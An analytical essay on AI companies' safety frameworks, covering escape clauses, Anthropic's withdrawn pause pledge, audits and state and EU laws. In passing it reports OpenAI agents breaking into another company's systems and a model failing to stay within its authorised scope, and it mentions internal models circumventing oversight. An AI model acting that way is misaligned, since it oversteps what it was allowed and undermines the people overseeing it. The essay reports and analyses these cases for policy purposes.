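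| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, on four conditions |

Anthropic's clause became much easier to use between 2023 and 2024. The early version required something close to a global emergency, while the later one required only a rival at the same level of ability with weaker safeguards. With several companies near the frontier and no common standard, the later condition could easily arise.

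OpenAI's clause covers chemical and biological weapons, one of the three areas that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks. Before using the clause, OpenAI promises to rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

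The promise of a public announcement is valuable because it gives outsiders a date and a decision to examine. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, relaxing safeguards further adds less to the total risk. The condition therefore becomes easier to meet as the rival behaves worse.

A powerful open-weight model might satisfy the trigger immediately, so OpenAI could arguably invoke the clause now. Whether it could do so honestly depends on how much danger a less protected ChatGPT would add.

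METR's own suggested clause, from 2023, was stricter. A developer that used it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Few companies would want to sign that statement, so the clause would probably have discouraged casual use.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to pause whenever it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level. Karnofsky led the rewriting, according to GovAI.

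Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every leading developer does, and if one stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

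Another reason, as GovAI explains, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, which could mislead everyone about the risk. Such a declaration could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. The concern has some force for a threshold like CB-2, because deciding whether a model has crossed it is largely a matter of judgement.

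Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if Anthropic can't make the commitment, nobody else has much reason to. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse, since many modelled their policies on Anthropic's. It thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit pledge would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Admitting high risk in a report and justifying deployment anyway would not provoke the same reaction.

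GovAI still came to see the change more favourably. It had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the escape clause had always made the pledge conditional. If Anthropic wasn't going to pause, it could either keep the pledge and eventually invoke the clause, or drop the pledge and explain why. GovAI prefers the second option because it is more honest. It adds that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should push harder for regulation, since only rules that bind everyone would solve a collective action problem.

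The collective action argument is much stronger for safeguards that take a long time to build. A company that waits a month to finish its classifiers against known weapons will hardly fall behind its competitors. Security against a determined state could take years, and a company that waited for it might no longer have a leading model. The argument is therefore a better reason to withdraw a promise of security against states than to withdraw the general promise to delay.

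Anthropic's new policy partly reflects this difference. The company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections for models that can help with known weapons, whatever its rivals do. Only the stronger security standard became a recommendation.

Karnofsky's escape clause and Anthropic's new policy rest on the same reasoning, but with an escape clause, the company keeps a demanding promise until a rival's behaviour justifies an exception. Anthropic now starts with a more modest promise and strengthens it if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change removes a practical benefit of the escape clause, under which a company would have had to say openly that it was relaxing its standards and why.

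### What would still delay a model

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses that lead. If all its leading competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist but couldn't automate AI research would trigger neither, even though the policy also contains thresholds for weapons.

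For known weapons, Anthropic promises safeguards but doesn't say what it would do if they stopped working, and GovAI considers it unclear whether the company would pause. For novel weapons, if a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic must now widen its protections and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to the threat.

The difference matters for a model such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed near the border of CB-2. The old policy's nearest equivalent to CB-2 was the threshold for helping state weapons programmes. It reserved safeguards beyond ASL-3 for that threshold and promised a pause if Anthropic couldn't provide them. Under the new policy, a finding that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would have required little more than the expanded safeguards Anthropic was already putting on Fable 5. This makes it easier for Anthropic to make an honest finding, as the company intended, but it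 also means that the finding triggers less protection.

Anthropic remains free to delay in other circumstances, and it added wording in April 2026 to make this clear. It now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve a model's safety even where no commitment applies.

Developers do sometimes delay without a binding rule. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). These cases are evidence that a developer can delay unilaterally despite competition. However, both concerned the behaviour of AI agents, and one followed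 an embarrassing incident. A developer whose model might help a novice make a weapon gets no such visible warning. With Fable 5, Anthropic blocked almost all biology rather than wait for a better classifier.

OpenAI's rules may change again. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life, beginning with isolated environments during research. Delaying public release would not address dangers during research.

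### Who checks

A promise to delay is worth little if only the company can tell when it applies. Anthropic's policy includes several checks. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 employees see the full version of each risk report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk from other developers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve.

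Full outside review of a risk report is mandatory only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Crossing a weapons threshold would not by itself make a review mandatory. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic can stop them from revealing secrets but not from criticising the company.

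Anthropic's 2024 check on its own record found that one round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin in its policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for admitting them, but an outside reviewer might have considered the lapse over the safety margin serious.

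Independent graders can examine the published policies without access to a company. Stelling and colleagues gave each of twelve companies 65 scores. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The table shows their results by part of the policy.

| Part of the policy | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
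| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies have the least excuse. They can appoint someone to be responsible for risk without solving a scientific problem first, whereas measuring whether a model can coach a novice is still unsolved. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

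These grades measure whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. Other grading schemes are broader, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators across six areas and covers much more than written policies.

### What the laws require

Legislators have built on these company policies instead of replacing them. The table compares three laws.

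| Law | Danger it names | Main duty | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | CBRN weapons, with the same casualty and damage figures as California | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
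| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Significantly lower barriers to CBRN attacks, or greater impact from them | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's wording is close to Karnofsky's original worry that AI could act as an expert adviser to anyone. It describes the quality of the help and doesn't mention novices, so advice to a trained biologist could count too. The help must contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This threshold is far below the scale of Covid-19, and a chemical attack in one city could reach it.

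The California law excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't argue that its model's answers are excluded because a rival's chatbot gives the same ones. In this respect, the law's baseline is stricter than the escape clauses.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its own capability thresholds and safeguards in a framework and then follow it. The law sets no threshold itself, prescribes no particular safeguard and doesn't order anyone to delay a model. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which partly answers the complaint that companies weaken their policies without explanation. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A developer could hardly violate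 a statement that it "may consider pausing".

The fine is also small. The duty to publish a framework applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Publicity and the risk of lawsuits probably matter more to these companies.

Companies can further limit their legal exposure by keeping their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets California's law and the EU code. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Separate documents are a sensible way to deal with different legal definitions, but they may leave states unable to enforce the stronger promises in the voluntary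 policies.

The arrangement also matters for the storage half of the commitment. In its legal document, OpenAI applies its risk assessment to released models and, in some cases, to models used internally. For internal models, it considers only the risk that they circumvent oversight. An unreleased model's knowledge of weapons therefore seems to fall outside the assessment, even though a thief who stole the weights could use it.

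The EU code is the closest thing to a legal duty to delay. A company that signs it agrees to proceed with a model only if it judges the severe risks acceptable, and must submit its framework to the AI Office. The company writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but a regulator can question them. For a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Signing is optional, so a company may try to show compliance with the Act in another way.

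The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Most company policies lack an external auditor. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and an auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. In October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

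### A stronger law that one developer wants

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes much stricter federal rules. Each large developer would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. The evaluator would see the complete risk report, test the most capable models and publish a verdict. To keep companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Fines would increase with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

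Anthropic also wants a way to block dangerous models but leaves the method open. In one version, an agency could prohibit further releases if a developer had skipped the evaluation, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency couldn't act on its own opinion of the risk, and might have to persuade a court. These limits would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they would also make the system depend on the quality of its evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature group of evaluators doesn't yet exist.

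The proposal would let someone other than the developer require a delay, which would give the commitment most of the force it now lacks. It would also remove the competitive reason not to delay, at least among companies under US law. Congress would override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the proposal and only on the same subjects.

The proposal would require developers to test for four dangers. Surprisingly, these include biological weapons but not chemical ones, although Anthropic's own thresholds cover both. The proposal's general definition of catastrophic risk could still include a chemical attack.

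### Karnofsky's timetable

In September 2024 Karnofsky sketched how the system might develop. For one to two years, more institutions would publish voluntary commitments and learn which practices worked. Formal standards and outside audits would then become more important. Perhaps two years from the start, legislators could begin writing the successful practices into law.

At first, the voluntary stage went roughly as he had imagined. Twelve companies had published policies by 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI had built safeguards they might not have built otherwise. But the promise that gave the policies their force weakened in 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its pledge.

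Law came earlier than Karnofsky expected, and before the standards and auditors that were supposed to prepare for it. The EU published its code of practice in July 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September, a year after Karnofsky's Carnegie paper. Because there was no agreed way to test a model or judge a safeguard, California could do little more than require companies to publish and follow their own methods. Karnofsky had wanted regulators to eventually be stricter than companies would be with themselves.

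The models also developed faster than the institutions. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards eight months after the paper appeared, before the standards stage had begun. Karnofsky had also cautioned that if dangerous abilities came within a few years, the commitments might not be developed enough to contain them.
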